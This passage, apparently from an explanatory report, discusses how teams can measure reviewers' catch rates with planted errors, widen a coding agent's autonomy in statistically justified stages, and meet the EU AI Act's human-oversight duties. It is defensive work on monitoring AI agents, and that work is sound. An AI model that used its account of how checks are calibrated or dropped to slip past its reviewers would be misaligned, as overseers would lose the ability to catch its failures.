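If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the estimate will make the agent look more reliable than it is. Planting only a few errors also makes the estimate imprecise. A team that catches 10 of 20 can be 95% confident only that its catch rate is between about 27% and 73%.

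### Widening autonomy in stages

A team that knows how well it checks can use its own record to decide when to check less. If failures are independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* is the value that gives the agent only a 5% chance of completing *n* tasks without one:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean tasks, the booking team can therefore claim a failure rate of at most 1%. The claim holds only if someone checked every task thoroughly, and it applies only to that version of the agent and that kind of task. If reviewers caught only 39% of failures, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did, the maximum failure rate would be about 2.5%. The neighbouring teams' 300 sessions don't support such a claim, because the booking team doesn't know whether anyone checked them.

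Whether 1% is low enough depends on what a failure costs. By the earlier rule, a check that costs *c* is worthwhile only if it catches more than one failure of cost *L* in every *L*/*c* tasks, so the team needs about 3*L*/*c* clean tasks before it can confidently drop the check. Suppose that each check takes ten minutes:

| What the agent may do without approval | Time lost to a failure | Clean, checked tasks needed |
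|---|---|---|
| Edit and test code on a disposable copy | Almost none | None |
| Merge small changes before release | 10 hours | 180 |
| Release changes to the live service | 50 hours | 900 |
| Change live customer data | 180 hours | 3,240 |

If the team's 300 clean tasks were all small merges, the team could let the agent make small merges without approval. It would need a separate record before doing the same for releases, since an agent that merges code well may still release it badly.

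The number of tasks needed doesn't depend on how good the check is. A careless reviewer finds fewer failures, but the team also loses less by doing without that reviewer. So a clean record can show that a check isn't worth doing even though the agent is failing often. Planted errors would reveal that the reviewer is missing failures, and the team could then improve the check instead of dropping it.

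After a serious failure, the team should move the agent back a stage and keep that failure in its count. Resetting the count to zero each time would make the test far too easy. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about an 80% chance of completing 300 tasks in a row without a failure at some point in its first 3,000. With one failure in *n* tasks, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 4.7/*n*, so the team needs about 470 tasks to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

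A model update also makes the agent's record weaker evidence, because the new version may fail in different ways. The team could move the new version back to disposable copies and have it repeat a few hundred old tasks before restoring its permissions. New kinds of work would still need live checks. At 100 tasks a month, the last stage in the table would take 32 months, and the agent would almost certainly change before then. The team should expect to keep approving changes to live data, or find a way to make those changes easier to undo.

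### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, notice problems, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

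These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The trade body Leaseurope says they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the amendment left the oversight duties for stand-alone systems unchanged.

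The Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for, so an agent isn't high-risk just because it acts by itself. *EU AI Omnibus* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education among the fields covered. The high-risk rules would probably apply to an agent that ranks job applicants but not to the booking team's coding agent.

Critics can argue that such requirements produce approval without attention. A company can appoint a reviewer, record thousands of approvals and comply on paper while the reviewer reads almost nothing. Passi and Singh warn that oversight can exist formally but fail in substance. Warning reviewers about automation bias may not help much either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, and a warning doesn't change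 those conditions.

But Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people usually have to confirm a match. Elsewhere, a company could combine automated checks, a few well-explained approvals, regular audits and a reliable way to stop the system. Regulators could also ask for evidence that reviewers can do their job, such as how long they have for each decision and how many planted errors they catch. If a company's reviewers caught only 14% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, the company would struggle to show that its oversight was effective, even with a complete approval log. The Act doesn't set a minimum catch rate, so regulators and courts will have to decide how much evidence to demand.
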